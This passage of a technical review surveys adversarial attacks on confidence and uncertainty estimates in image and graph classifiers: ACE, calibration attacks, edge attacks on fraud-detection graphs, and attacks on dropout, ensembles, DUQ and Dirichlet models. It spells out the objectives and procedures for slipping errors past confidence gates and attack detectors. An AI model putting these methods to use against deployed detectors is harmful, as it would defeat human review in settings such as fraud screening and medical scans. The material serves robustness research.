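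To judge any such arrangement, an operator needs to know what share of attacked inputs end up both wrong and accepted, at thresholds fixed in advance on clean data. None of these experiments reports that share directly. Attack success and detection AUROC can each be misleadingly reassuring or alarming, as they are in the rows at λ = 5. Carlini and Wagner made a related recommendation in 2017, that detection papers should at least report how many attacks their detectors catch while flagging 1% of clean inputs.

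The trade-off also protects only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. When the label is already wrong, the stability term in the adaptive objective helps the attacker from the first step, because it reinforces the wrong prediction. The file at −0.4 in the linear example had the same wrong label before and after the attack. It needed a smaller change than any correctly flagged file and never passed through the region near the boundary where dropout runs disagree.

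## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label alone

Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation) lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing the label.

Suppose a detector makes ten predictions. Eight are right, with confidences from 0.98 down to 0.84 in steps of 0.02, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.89 accepts the top five, all of them right. An attacker then lowers the confidence of each right prediction by 0.10 and raises the wrong ones to 0.95 and 0.90, which makes them the two most confident.

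| | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, threshold at 0.89 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| After, operator still accepts the top half | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| After, operator keeps the threshold at 0.89 | 80% | 20% | 100% |

An operator who keeps the old threshold now accepts two predictions, both wrong. But the fall in coverage from 50% to 20% is a warning. An attacker who wanted to avoid it could raise the confidence of only the wrong predictions. In a stream of thousands of inputs, a few extra acceptances would barely change coverage.

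### How ACE works

For each input x, the attacker gets the predicted label ŷ from the target and computes the direction in which confidence in that label rises:

η = sign(∇ₓ κ(x, ŷ))

In the black-box version, this gradient comes from the substitute models. If the prediction is right, the attacker steps against the gradient, and if it is wrong, along it:

x′ = x − ε · η  when ŷ is right

x′ = x + ε · η  when ŷ is wrong

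The attacker then queries the target for the label of x′. If the label has changed, the attacker halves ε and tries again in the same direction. After 15 failed attempts, the attacker leaves the input unchanged. This check matters mostly for correctly classified inputs, because the attack moves them towards the class boundary and normally moves misclassified inputs away from it. The procedure needs one gradient and at most 16 label queries per input.

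An ordinary attack fails if it doesn't push the input across the class boundary, but ACE does some damage as soon as the network is more confident in one wrong answer than in one right answer. Galil and El-Yaniv show a network that correctly labels a tank with high confidence and mistakes binoculars for a tank with low confidence. After the attack, the network is more confident in its wrong label for the binoculars than in its correct label for the tank.

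The table gives results for ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, as AURC multiplied by 1,000, with softmax as the confidence score and ε = 0.005. ACE left accuracy unchanged in every case, for example at 76.01% for ResNet50. The last two columns are calculated from each network's error rate e. They give the AURC of a random ranking, which is e, and of the worst possible ranking, which is e · (1 + ln(1/e)).

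| Network | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Random ranking | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

The white-box attacks make the confidence ranking almost as bad as it can be without changing any labels. EfficientNetB0 gets 22.3% of the images wrong, so the worst ranking would put all of those mistakes at the top. Under attack, almost all of the most confident 20% of its predictions were wrong.

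The black-box figure for ResNet50 is the most striking in its column but probably the least typical. The substitutes were ten other ResNet50 networks, so the attacker had in effect guessed the target's architecture. Against the other four networks, the same attack made the ranking much worse, but it was still better than chance. All five rankings became worse than chance only with a budget ten times larger, 0.05. For VGG16 at coverage above 60%, however, selective risk was higher at 0.005 than at 0.05, perhaps because a single long step overshoots. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that taking many short steps, as in PGD, would fix this.

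These changes are very small, and some would be lost in an image file. Ordinary files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, about 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding would erase a change of less than about 0.002. A change of 0.005 would be rounded to one level and survive. The white-box attack also raised ResNet50's AURC from 69.9 to 269 at ε = 0.0005, but an attacker could do that only by feeding unrounded numbers straight into the network.

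### Knowing which predictions are wrong

An attacker using ACE has to know whether each prediction is right before choosing whether to raise or lower its confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest two substitutes for the true labels. One is the answers of a different, accurate model. This would fail on images that both models get wrong in the same way, because the attacker would take the target's answer for correct and lower its confidence, which would send the mistake to review.

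The other substitute uses the predicted label, whether or not it is correct. An attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence whenever the model predicts that an applicant will repay, and lower it whenever the model predicts default. Some good applicants would benefit too, but the lender would still approve more bad loans.

The need for true labels is a much smaller obstacle when attackers alter their own inputs. Someone who writes a malicious program or forges a document knows what it is, so they only need the predicted label to tell whether the detector has already missed it. The requirement mainly limits attackers who tamper with other people's inputs, such as a hospital's scans, on the way to the model.

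Galil and El-Yaniv also used ACE against ensembles, dropout sampling and SelectiveNet, and did considerable damage to all three.

### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues set out four attacks, which they call calibration attacks, and measured mainly how far each one pulls confidence away from accuracy. Let k be the predicted class and pₖ its probability. An underconfidence attack shrinks the lead over the runner-up:

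minimise pₖ(x′) − (highest probability of any other class)

An overconfidence attack pushes the probability towards one:

minimise 1 − pₖ(x′)

The overconfidence and underconfidence attacks must both keep the change within ε and leave the label unchanged. The maximum miscalibration attack combines them by ACE's rule, using the overconfidence attack on wrong predictions and the underconfidence attack on right ones, so it also needs the true labels. The random confidence attack, which doesn't need true labels, draws a random target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each input, where K is the number of classes, and moves the score towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme but are largely meaningless.

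The black-box versions use a random search called Square Attack. In each round, the attacker changes a square patch of pixels at a random position, queries the model for its probabilities, and keeps the change only if the objective improves and the label stays the same. The search stops when the objective falls below 0.01 or after 1,000 rounds. Unlike black-box ACE, this search needs no substitute model.

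There is a ceiling on the calibration error that such an attack can cause. If a classifier has accuracy q, the worst outcome is that every wrong answer has confidence 1 and every right answer has the minimum, 1/K. The wrong answers, a share of 1 − q, are then off by 1, and the right ones by 1 − 1/K:

maximum ECE = (1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

The ceiling on calibration error is 0.991 with 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, but 0.525 for a two-class detector with 95% accuracy. Calibration errors measured on problems with many classes can therefore be higher than the maximum possible for a tumour detector.

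The main tests used 500 images per data set, a budget of 0.05, and two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the attention-based Vision Transformer (ViT). Each cell shows ResNet-50's ECE followed by its mean confidence. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 (88.1% accurate) | Caltech-101 (96.6%) | German traffic signs (97.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 / 0.916 | 0.035 / 0.936 | 0.019 / 0.980 |
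| Underconfidence | 0.540 / 0.465 | 0.361 / 0.605 | 0.396 / 0.591 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 / 0.996 | 0.028 / 0.992 | 0.029 / 0.998 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 / 0.502 | 0.397 / 0.618 | 0.419 / 0.597 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 / 0.514 | 0.344 / 0.638 | 0.399 / 0.599 |

The highest ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.606, is far below the ceiling of 0.991. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of rounds, but the attack's objective seems a more likely cause, because in their own tests the error levelled off after about 500 rounds and barely rose when they allowed 5,000. The objective reaches its minimum as soon as two classes tie, so two classes at 0.5 each minimize it as well as a hundred classes at 0.01 each. If every right answer stopped at 0.5 and every wrong one reached 1, ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 = 0.56, close to the measured value. The shortfall doesn't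 matter to an attacker who only wants to send right answers to review, since 0.5 is already below almost any threshold.

The white-box versions, which use ten steps of PGD, were weaker on CIFAR-100, which is odd because the attacker has more information. Maximum miscalibration reached an ECE of only 0.187 on ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the gradient steps that move confidence most also tend to flip the label, so the attack has to discard them. They therefore applied only a random part of each update. Each step could still move a pixel by 5/255, about 0.02, which is roughly nine times the average change white-box ACE made for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Shortening the step until the label holds, as ACE does, might have worked better here too, so the weak results are poor evidence that white-box access is of little use.

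### Why calibration monitoring can miss overconfidence

The overconfidence attack raised mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.996, but ECE rose only from 0.052 to 0.124. ECE fell on Caltech-101, and with ViT it fell on all three data sets, so in four of the six cases the network looked better calibrated under attack than before.

This follows from the definition of ECE. If an attack pushes every confidence to 1, all predictions land in the top bin, where average confidence is 1 and accuracy is the overall accuracy q:

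ECE = 1 − q

An accurate model therefore cannot show a large calibration error under pure overconfidence. For the CIFAR-100 network the limit is 0.119, close to the measured 0.124. If the model was somewhat underconfident before the attack, the attack corrects that and lowers the ECE. This was the case for the Caltech-101 network, which had a mean confidence of 93.6% and an accuracy of 96.6%.

The ECE greatly understates the damage to a confidence gate. On CIFAR-100, 11.9% of the answers are wrong, yet the mean confidence over all answers is 0.996. Even if every right answer scored exactly 1, the wrong ones would have to average about 0.97. A gate at 0.9 would accept most of the mistakes and send almost nothing to reviewers.

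An attacker who changes only a few inputs is even harder to detect by monitoring ECE. Changing one of n confidence scores can move that prediction to another bin, which changes ECE by at most 2/n. Suppose a gate accepts 8,000 of 10,000 inputs and 40 of the accepted ones are wrong. If an attacker raises another 50 wrong predictions above the threshold, the selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) more than doubles, from 0.5% to 1.1%, while ECE changes by at most 0.01. Monitoring selective risk would work better, but someone would have to check a sample of accepted cases by hand, which is the work the gate is meant to save.

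### Lowering confidence is cheaper than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues compared the two directions using test images whose confidence was within one percentage point of 80% or 90%. They counted the queries needed to move each image's confidence by ten points and averaged the counts.

| Network and data | From 80%: lower / raise | From 90%: lower / raise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.5 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 36.5 |
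| ResNet, traffic signs | 9.2 / 18.6 | 11.7 / 98.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 8.8 / 55.8 | 20.0 / 883.7 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 16.1 / 140.1 | 31.0 / 235.3 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every pairing tested. Part of the gap comes from the shape of softmax. With two classes, going from 0.9 down to 0.8 takes a change of 0.8 in the logit, while going from 0.9 up to 0.99 takes 2.4. A ten-point rise from 90% would require 100%, which softmax can approach but never reach. The 884 queries for ViT are close to the cap of 1,000 rounds, so many of those images probably never reached the target. Their mean confidence still ended at 97.1%, enough to pass a 95% threshold.

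The averages for the full attacks seem to contradict this, but most images already had a confidence above about 0.99, so the overconfidence search stopped almost at once. Across all CIFAR-100 test images, the overconfidence attack on ResNet took 16 queries on average, with a median of one, while the underconfidence attack took 74 on average.

On these figures, an attacker needs fewer queries to flood reviewers with sound cases than to push a doubtful case past the gate. A limit on queries per user would therefore hinder overconfidence attacks more than underconfidence attacks, although an attacker could easily make even 900 queries if nobody were counting them.

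The maximum miscalibration attack needed more queries on larger networks, averaging 53 for an 18-layer ResNet and 81 for a 152-layer one, with no clear difference in the damage done. Attackers can also work without querying the target model, by building the attack on a different one. When Obadinma and colleagues built underconfidence attacks on ViT and fed the altered CIFAR-100 images to ResNet, ResNet's mean confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.780, or to 0.729 with the white-box version. A direct attack lowers confidence much more, but the smaller drop would still send many extra images to review.

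### What attack detectors still catch

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that a filter for tampered inputs would have difficulty detecting ACE's small changes, but they did not test one. Obadinma and colleagues tested three such filters on ResNet-50. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an image's neighbours are spread out inside the network. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class. SpectralDefense uses the image's frequency content. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked CIFAR-100 images from clean ones.

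| Detector | Black-box: ordinary attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | White-box: ordinary attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.937 | 0.645 | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.993 | 0.831 | 0.967 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.942 |

All three got worse, some drastically. SpectralDefense classified 98% of images correctly under the ordinary black-box attack, 65.5% under the underconfidence attack, and 50.5% under the overconfidence attack, about what random guessing would achieve.

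That last number may exaggerate the danger, though. The black-box overconfidence search stops almost immediately on most images, so many of the "attacked" images are probably nearly identical to the originals and give a detector little to find. A fairer test would include only images that started below the threshold and ended above it. The white-box overconfidence attack, which runs for ten steps, was easy to detect, with AUROCs between 0.887 and 0.967. On traffic signs, every detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.87 against all the white-box attacks.

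A filter trained to catch label-changing attacks gives some protection against attacks that change only the confidence, but an operator cannot assume it will detect them at its advertised rate. Inspecting heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's decision helps even less, because the maps hardly changed after an attack, especially an overconfidence attack.

### Changing edges instead of pixels

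Some detectors classify the members of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. A graph neural network treats each account as a node and each payment link as an edge, and predicts a node's class from its own features and those of its neighbours. A fraudster may be unable to change their recorded age or address but can easily make new payments. They could make a wrong "legitimate" label more confident by trading with trusted accounts. If they are correctly labelled as a fraudster, dealing with both honest and fraudulent accounts could lower their fraud score from, say, 99% to 60%, which is too low for automatic action.

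*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the calibration attacks to this setting. It assumed a white-box attacker who can add or remove only edges that touch the target node. The simplest version of the attack estimates how much flipping each possible edge would change the objective, flips the edge with the largest effect, and repeats.

This often fails because an edge is either there or not. A pixel attacker whose step flips the label can take a shorter one, as in ACE, but nobody can add a tenth of an edge, and a single edge may be enough to change the label. The underconfidence objective makes this worse, because it lifts the runner-up while lowering the leader until one more edge makes them swap places. Dang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even spread over the K classes:

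Σₖ pₖ · ln(K · pₖ)

This is zero only when every class has probability 1/K, so a tie between two classes is no longer good enough. They also estimate, for each candidate edge, what the leader's margin over the runner-up would be after the change:

R = (p_first − p_second) + estimated change in (p_first − p_second)

The attack multiplies each edge's estimated benefit by R, which lowers the score of edges that would probably flip the label. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores the original label. It uses beam search, keeping several promising graphs at each step instead of following one sequence of edits.

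In a test of 100 underconfidence attacks, the full method succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average. The simple version succeeded 76 times and lowered it by 0.285. Flipping random edges around the node also succeeded every time and lowered it by 0.237, about two-thirds as much as the full method. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from how strongly these models react to any change in a node's connections, and an attacker without access to gradients could still exploit it.

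The effect on ECE depended on the dataset and the calibration method. With temperature scaling (the one-parameter correction of Guo and colleagues), ECE on PubMed, a network of medical papers linked by citations, was 0.074 under the simple attack and 0.135 under the full one. On Cora, another citation network, the corresponding values were 0.048 and 0.089. DCGC, a calibration method that adjusts edge weights, kept ECE on Cora at 0.028 under both attacks. If the experiments used the class-by-class form of ECE that appears in the paper's proofs, these values are not comparable with the image results, because averaging over classes usually lowers the value.

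Overconfidence attacks changed ECE only slightly, as they had with images. With temperature scaling, ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.070 on Cora and fell from 0.047 to 0.041 on Citeseer, a third citation network.

Dang and colleagues nevertheless claim to prove that more accurate models are more vulnerable in both directions. For underconfidence this holds: if every confidence falls to 1/K, ordinary ECE is q − 1/K, which grows with accuracy. For overconfidence they derive

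ECE = [ (K − 2) · q + 1 ] / K

which also grows with accuracy, but the formula cannot be right. A model that is always correct and always fully confident has no calibration error, yet with two classes the formula gives 0.5. The mistake is in how the proof counts the nodes to which the model gives zero probability of belonging to a class. It credits correct predictions of other classes as members of the class in question, against the paper's own definition. With that corrected, the class-by-class error is 2(1 − q)/K, which shrinks as accuracy improves, just as the ordinary ECE of 1 − q does.

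It is unclear how well the attack would work against a real bank. It needs the model's gradients, and it treats adding and removing edges as equally possible, although a fraudster can make new payments but can hardly delete old ones from the bank's records. Dang and colleagues present the attack as a worst-case analysis. A version that only adds edges and is guided by a substitute model would be closer to what the fraudster in their example could do.

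## How ensembles, dropout and other uncertainty estimators fail

A softmax score comes from one pass through one network, so an attacker needs only one gradient to change it. Uncertainty estimators use more information, such as the disagreement among several networks, the distance from the training data, or a second output trained to predict errors. Operators accept the extra computing because they hope the confidence estimate will be harder to manipulate.

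Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more knowledge. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten mark that could be a 5 or an S, and epistemic uncertainty with someone who knows nothing about mushrooms judging whether one is poisonous.

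Monte Carlo dropout, the method in Feinman and colleagues' detector, estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually use the entropy of the average output over many dropout runs to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance across the runs to measure epistemic uncertainty. The two can differ widely. If every run gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is zero but the entropy is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. If every run gives 0.99 and 0.01, the variance is also zero but the entropy is only 0.06. An attacker who only makes the runs agree may therefore leave the entropy high.

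### Three ways to lower uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues (2023) compared three objectives. The minimum variance attack minimises the variance that Feinman and colleagues' detector measures, which makes the dropout runs, or the networks in an ensemble, agree.

The automatic-target attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, picks the most likely wrong class c and raises its average probability over the separate outputs Fᵣ:

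minimise −ln( average of Fᵣ(x + δ) for class c )

The stabilising attack uses the same formula, but c is the class the model already ranks first, right or wrong, so unlike ACE it doesn't need the true label.

The choice of c matters a great deal when the label is right before the attack. Suppose three dropout runs on a two-class image give logits of m − 1, m and m + 1, where a positive logit means the right class and m starts at 1. The table gives the variance, summed over both classes, after attacks that can shift m by a given amount.

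| Shift in m | Stabilising attack | Automatic-target attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 (m = 1) | 0.049 (m = 1) |
| 1 | 0.017 (m = 2) | 0.071 (m = 0) |
| 2 | 0.0036 (m = 3) | 0.049 (m = −1) |
| 4 | 0.0001 (m = 5) | 0.0036 (m = −3) |

To change the label, the automatic-target attack has to move the image through m = 0, where the runs split between the classes and the variance peaks. The image must shift by 2 before the variance returns to its starting value. The stabilising attack moves the image away from the boundary, so the variance falls from the first step. If the model's prediction is wrong from the start, the most likely wrong class is the predicted one, so the two attacks are identical and neither passes through the peak.

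Ledda and colleagues saw both stages in their experiments. A standard attack saves an altered image once it fools the classifier, which can leave that image near the peak. When the researchers instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty fell steadily as the budget grew.

In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), dropout seemed to be good at detecting attacks. The model classified one unaltered image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. FGSM and PGD attacks caused it to misclassify the image and raised the uncertainty well above that. Both attacks targeted the label, so we can infer little from this result about what a stabilising attack would do.

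### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues ran their attacks on CIFAR-10 with three sizes of ResNet. Some networks used dropout during both training and testing, others used it only during testing, and the ensembles averaged five networks. The white-box attacker took 150 PGD steps, used 30 dropout runs per step, and could change each pixel by between 1/255 and 8/255.

The stabilising attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the other two attacks did, without reducing accuracy. The minimum variance attack was weaker, especially at lowering entropy, as the example with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 suggests. Networks that used dropout only during testing started with higher variance, so it was harder to reduce to zero.

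One test of unfamiliar inputs mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the model had never seen. The test rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Without an attack, all the estimators rejected unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the changes to the unfamiliar images grew, the rejection order worsened until the system rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

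The next table shows how much harm that reversal does if the model labels 95% of the familiar images correctly and the order within each group is random.

| Share rejected | Unfamiliar images rejected first | Random order | Familiar images rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% accurate | 38% | 38% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| 40% | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| 60% | 95% | 38% | 0% |

Once the order has reversed, an operator who notices too many errors and tightens the threshold makes the error rate worse.

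*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports a similar test on its small digit network, with equal numbers of digits and letters. The paper's entropy attack sharply reduced accuracy, whatever share of the images the system kept. Attackers may not need white-box access. In another experiment, a winery reports slightly altered measurements to raise the value that a Bayesian network assigns to its wine from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who had the training data but the wrong network architecture did almost as well as one with full access. With only a third of the data, the attacker missed the target by 0.73. These attacks targeted the predicted value, but attacks on the whole predicted distribution, including its spread, also transferred well unless the attacker knew only the least informative measurements.

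Image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, needed a different objective. Uncertainty is naturally high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, Ledda and colleagues lowered the overall variance with the minimum variance attack at a budget of 2/255, but the edges stayed uncertain. They then pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background:

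minimise −Σ over pixels of ln( probability of the background class )

This removed the edges along with the objects, and both kinds of uncertainty fell at every pixel. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong class changed a large part of the map but lowered uncertainty less. They show only two photographs, so the success rate is unknown. In a tumour scan, the corresponding result would be an empty map with no uncertain region to draw a doctor's attention.

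### Attacking softmax instead of the estimator

Galil and El-Yaniv tried two versions of ACE on Monte Carlo dropout. The direct attack follows the gradient of the entropy or variance over all the dropout passes. The indirect attack follows the softmax gradient of a single pass without dropout. The table gives their white-box results on ImageNet at ε = 0.005, as AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Confidence measure and network | No attack | Direct attack | Attack on softmax |
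|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, MobileNetV2, 30 runs | 95 | 588 | 623 |
| Entropy, VGG16, 30 runs | 86 | 434 | 503 |
| Entropy, VGG16, 10 runs | 87 | 521 | 408 |
| Variance, MobileNetV2, 10 runs | 120 | 453 | 624 |
| Variance, VGG16, 10 runs | 112 | 415 | 566 |

In four of the five rows, the attack on softmax did more damage. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that attacking softmax gives more direct control over the distance to the class boundary. Another reason may be that the direct attack on variance used less of its budget, because it had to halve its step more often to keep the labels unchanged. On MobileNetV2 its average change was 0.0015, against 0.0019 for the softmax attack.

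VGG16's exception is weak evidence because its entropy results are odd. When the number of runs rises from 10 to 30, the AURC moves by about 90 points, in opposite directions for the two attacks, while the other quality scores in the same tests barely change. At the smallest budget, 0.00005, the direct attack on entropy was slightly stronger on both networks.

Ignoring the estimator also helped in other attacks. The stabilising attack, which raises a class probability, beat the minimum variance attack, and Carlini and Wagner succeeded against dropout only after removing variance from their objective. Keeping the estimator secret is therefore weak protection, because an attacker can do serious damage with the ordinary softmax gradient. ACE was tested on dropout variance two years before the 2023 work by Ledda and colleagues, which their 2024 paper describes as the only study of epistemic uncertainty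 in this context.

Dropout helped slightly against black-box attackers. With 30 runs and ε = 0.005, AURC under attack was 213 for MobileNetV2 and 189 for VGG16, compared with 237 and 208 for plain softmax. More runs made no difference. Without an attack, dropout made the ranking a little worse.

SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selector head, which learns to accept a chosen share of inputs with as few errors as possible. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two such networks trained on CIFAR-10, with full access to the models and ε = 0.005. They kept coverage fixed, so the selector head accepted as many images after the attack as before.

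| Backbone | Coverage | Selective risk, no attack | Attack on the selector | Attack on softmax | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |

The last column comes from each network's overall error rate. The VGG16 version mislabels 6.46% of all images, and if all of those mistakes are among the 77.8% of images it accepts, selective risk is 6.46 / 77.8, or 8.30%. After the attack, 8.29% of the accepted labels were wrong, so the gate accepted practically every mistake. Out of 10,000 test images, it accepted about 52 wrong labels before the attack and 645 of the 646 after it.

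### Do ensembles help?

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their outputs. ACE uses that average as the confidence score. The table gives Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box results for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, again as AURC multiplied by 1,000. It also gives the value for the worst possible ranking, calculated from each error rate.

| Networks averaged | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
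|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

At the smaller budget, the ensembles are clearly better. The single network's ranking is worse than random, while ten networks keep AURC at about a quarter of its worst possible value. At ε = 0.005 the advantage is nearly gone, with AURC at 95% of the worst possible value for one network and 92% for ten. The attack needed larger input changes against ten networks, averaging 0.0033 compared with 0.0022 against one.

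Ensembles also did better in the black-box tests. When the attacker used other ResNet50 networks as substitutes, a single ResNet50 had an AURC of 437 and an ensemble of five had 279. With substitutes of different architectures, the ensemble's AURC was 182.

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that ensembles are more resilient than single networks, and larger ensembles more so, but Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust technique they tested. On CIFAR-10, ensembles and networks trained with dropout started with similar variance, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it fell to around 10⁻⁶ for the ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout.

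| | ACE | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles compared with | one network | Monte Carlo dropout and DUQ |
| Access | white-box and black-box | white-box |
| Objective | lower confidence in right answers, raise it in wrong ones | lower uncertainty whether or not the answer is right |
| Optimisation | one gradient, with smaller steps if the label flips | 150 steps |
| Main measure | AURC | variance, entropy, accuracy after rejection |
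| Ensemble size | 3, 5 and 10 | 5 |
| Largest white-box budget | 0.005, about 1.3/255 | 8/255 |
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |

Most of the conflict comes from the first row. An ensemble can be harder to attack than one network and still easier to attack than dropout. The attack budgets also barely overlap. The largest budget in ACE's white-box ensemble tests, where the ensemble's advantage was already disappearing, is close to the smallest in the other study.

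The variance figures also make the difference look larger than it is. When all the networks agree confidently, variance shrinks roughly as exp(−2m), where m is the average logit in the earlier example. If the spread between networks stays the same, a hundredfold drop in variance requires the average logit to rise by only about 2.3. Both variances are far below the 0.02 threshold that Carlini and Wagner used for the dropout detector, so the detector would accept the input either way.

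Ledda and colleagues also found dropout the most robust in their mixed test of familiar and unfamiliar images, which measures ranking, but ACE's results suggest that ensembles are more robust. At ε = 0.0005, AURC under attack was 8% to 9% lower with dropout than with softmax on the same network, and 42% lower when five networks were averaged. However, ACE used different architectures for dropout and for ensembles, so this evidence is indirect.

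One plausible reason ensembles do worse against a strong attacker is that the attacker can optimise against the exact five networks that will evaluate the input, whereas dropout draws new random networks for every test. The comparison also used 100 runs for dropout and only five for the ensemble. Ledda and colleagues expect a larger ensemble to be more robust, and ACE's results with three to ten networks support that.

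Together, the two studies show that attackers need larger input changes when more networks are averaged, but that white-box attackers can still succeed with changes too small to see. The studies can't establish whether an ensemble or dropout is better. That would require testing both with the same architecture, the same number of passes, an attack adapted to each method, and a gate threshold fixed on clean data.

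### Distance to a class centre

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) estimates uncertainty without repeated runs. Training gives each class a centre, or centroid, in the network's internal feature space. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. An input far from every centroid should go to review.

To attack DUQ, Ledda and colleagues chose the nearest centroid e_c and moved the input's features f towards it:

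minimise distance( f(x + δ), e_c )

DUQ has no randomness to average over, so this takes a single gradient per step. An attacker who also wants to change the label can aim for a wrong centroid. The uncertainty still rises on the way from one centroid to the other, but past the halfway point, moving closer to the wrong centroid lowers the uncertainty and makes the wrong label more secure. Ledda and colleagues therefore consider DUQ easier to attack when the attacker wants both a wrong label and low uncertainty.

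With the mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, small changes quickly damaged DUQ's rejection order, but accuracy after rejection never fell to zero, even at larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images start too far from the centroids for the attack to bring them close. A simpler explanation is that the attack on DUQ may have been weaker than those on dropout and ensembles. It took ten steps of 0.001, so unless it started from a random point, it could not change any pixel by more than 0.01, or about 2.6/255, whatever the budget. The attacks on dropout and ensembles had 150 steps of 0.002.

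### Dirichlet and evidential models

A Dirichlet model outputs one positive number αₖ per class. The probability of class k is αₖ / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of these numbers and indicates how much evidence supports the prediction. Outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the second has ten times the evidence. The α values describe a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and the uncertainty score is that distribution's differential entropy, which measures how spread out it is. Computing the prediction and its score takes one pass through the network.

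Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four of these models. PostNet estimates the density of the training data, PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar data, DDNet learns to reproduce the outputs of an ensemble, and EvNet learns evidence directly from the labels. They first ran an ordinary PGD attack to change the predicted label and checked whether differential entropy separated attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 50 for chance and 30.7 for a completely inverted ranking when there are equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

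| Attack radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| DDNet | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| PriorNet | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| EvNet | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

The radius limits the total size of the change. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over an image, is about 2.3/255 per colour value. For three of the models, detection improves up to a radius of 0.2 and then gets worse, as one would expect if small attacks leave images near the boundary and larger ones push them well past it. At a radius of 4, PostNet and DDNet assign higher certainty to almost every attacked image than to the clean ones, although the attack did not target uncertainty.

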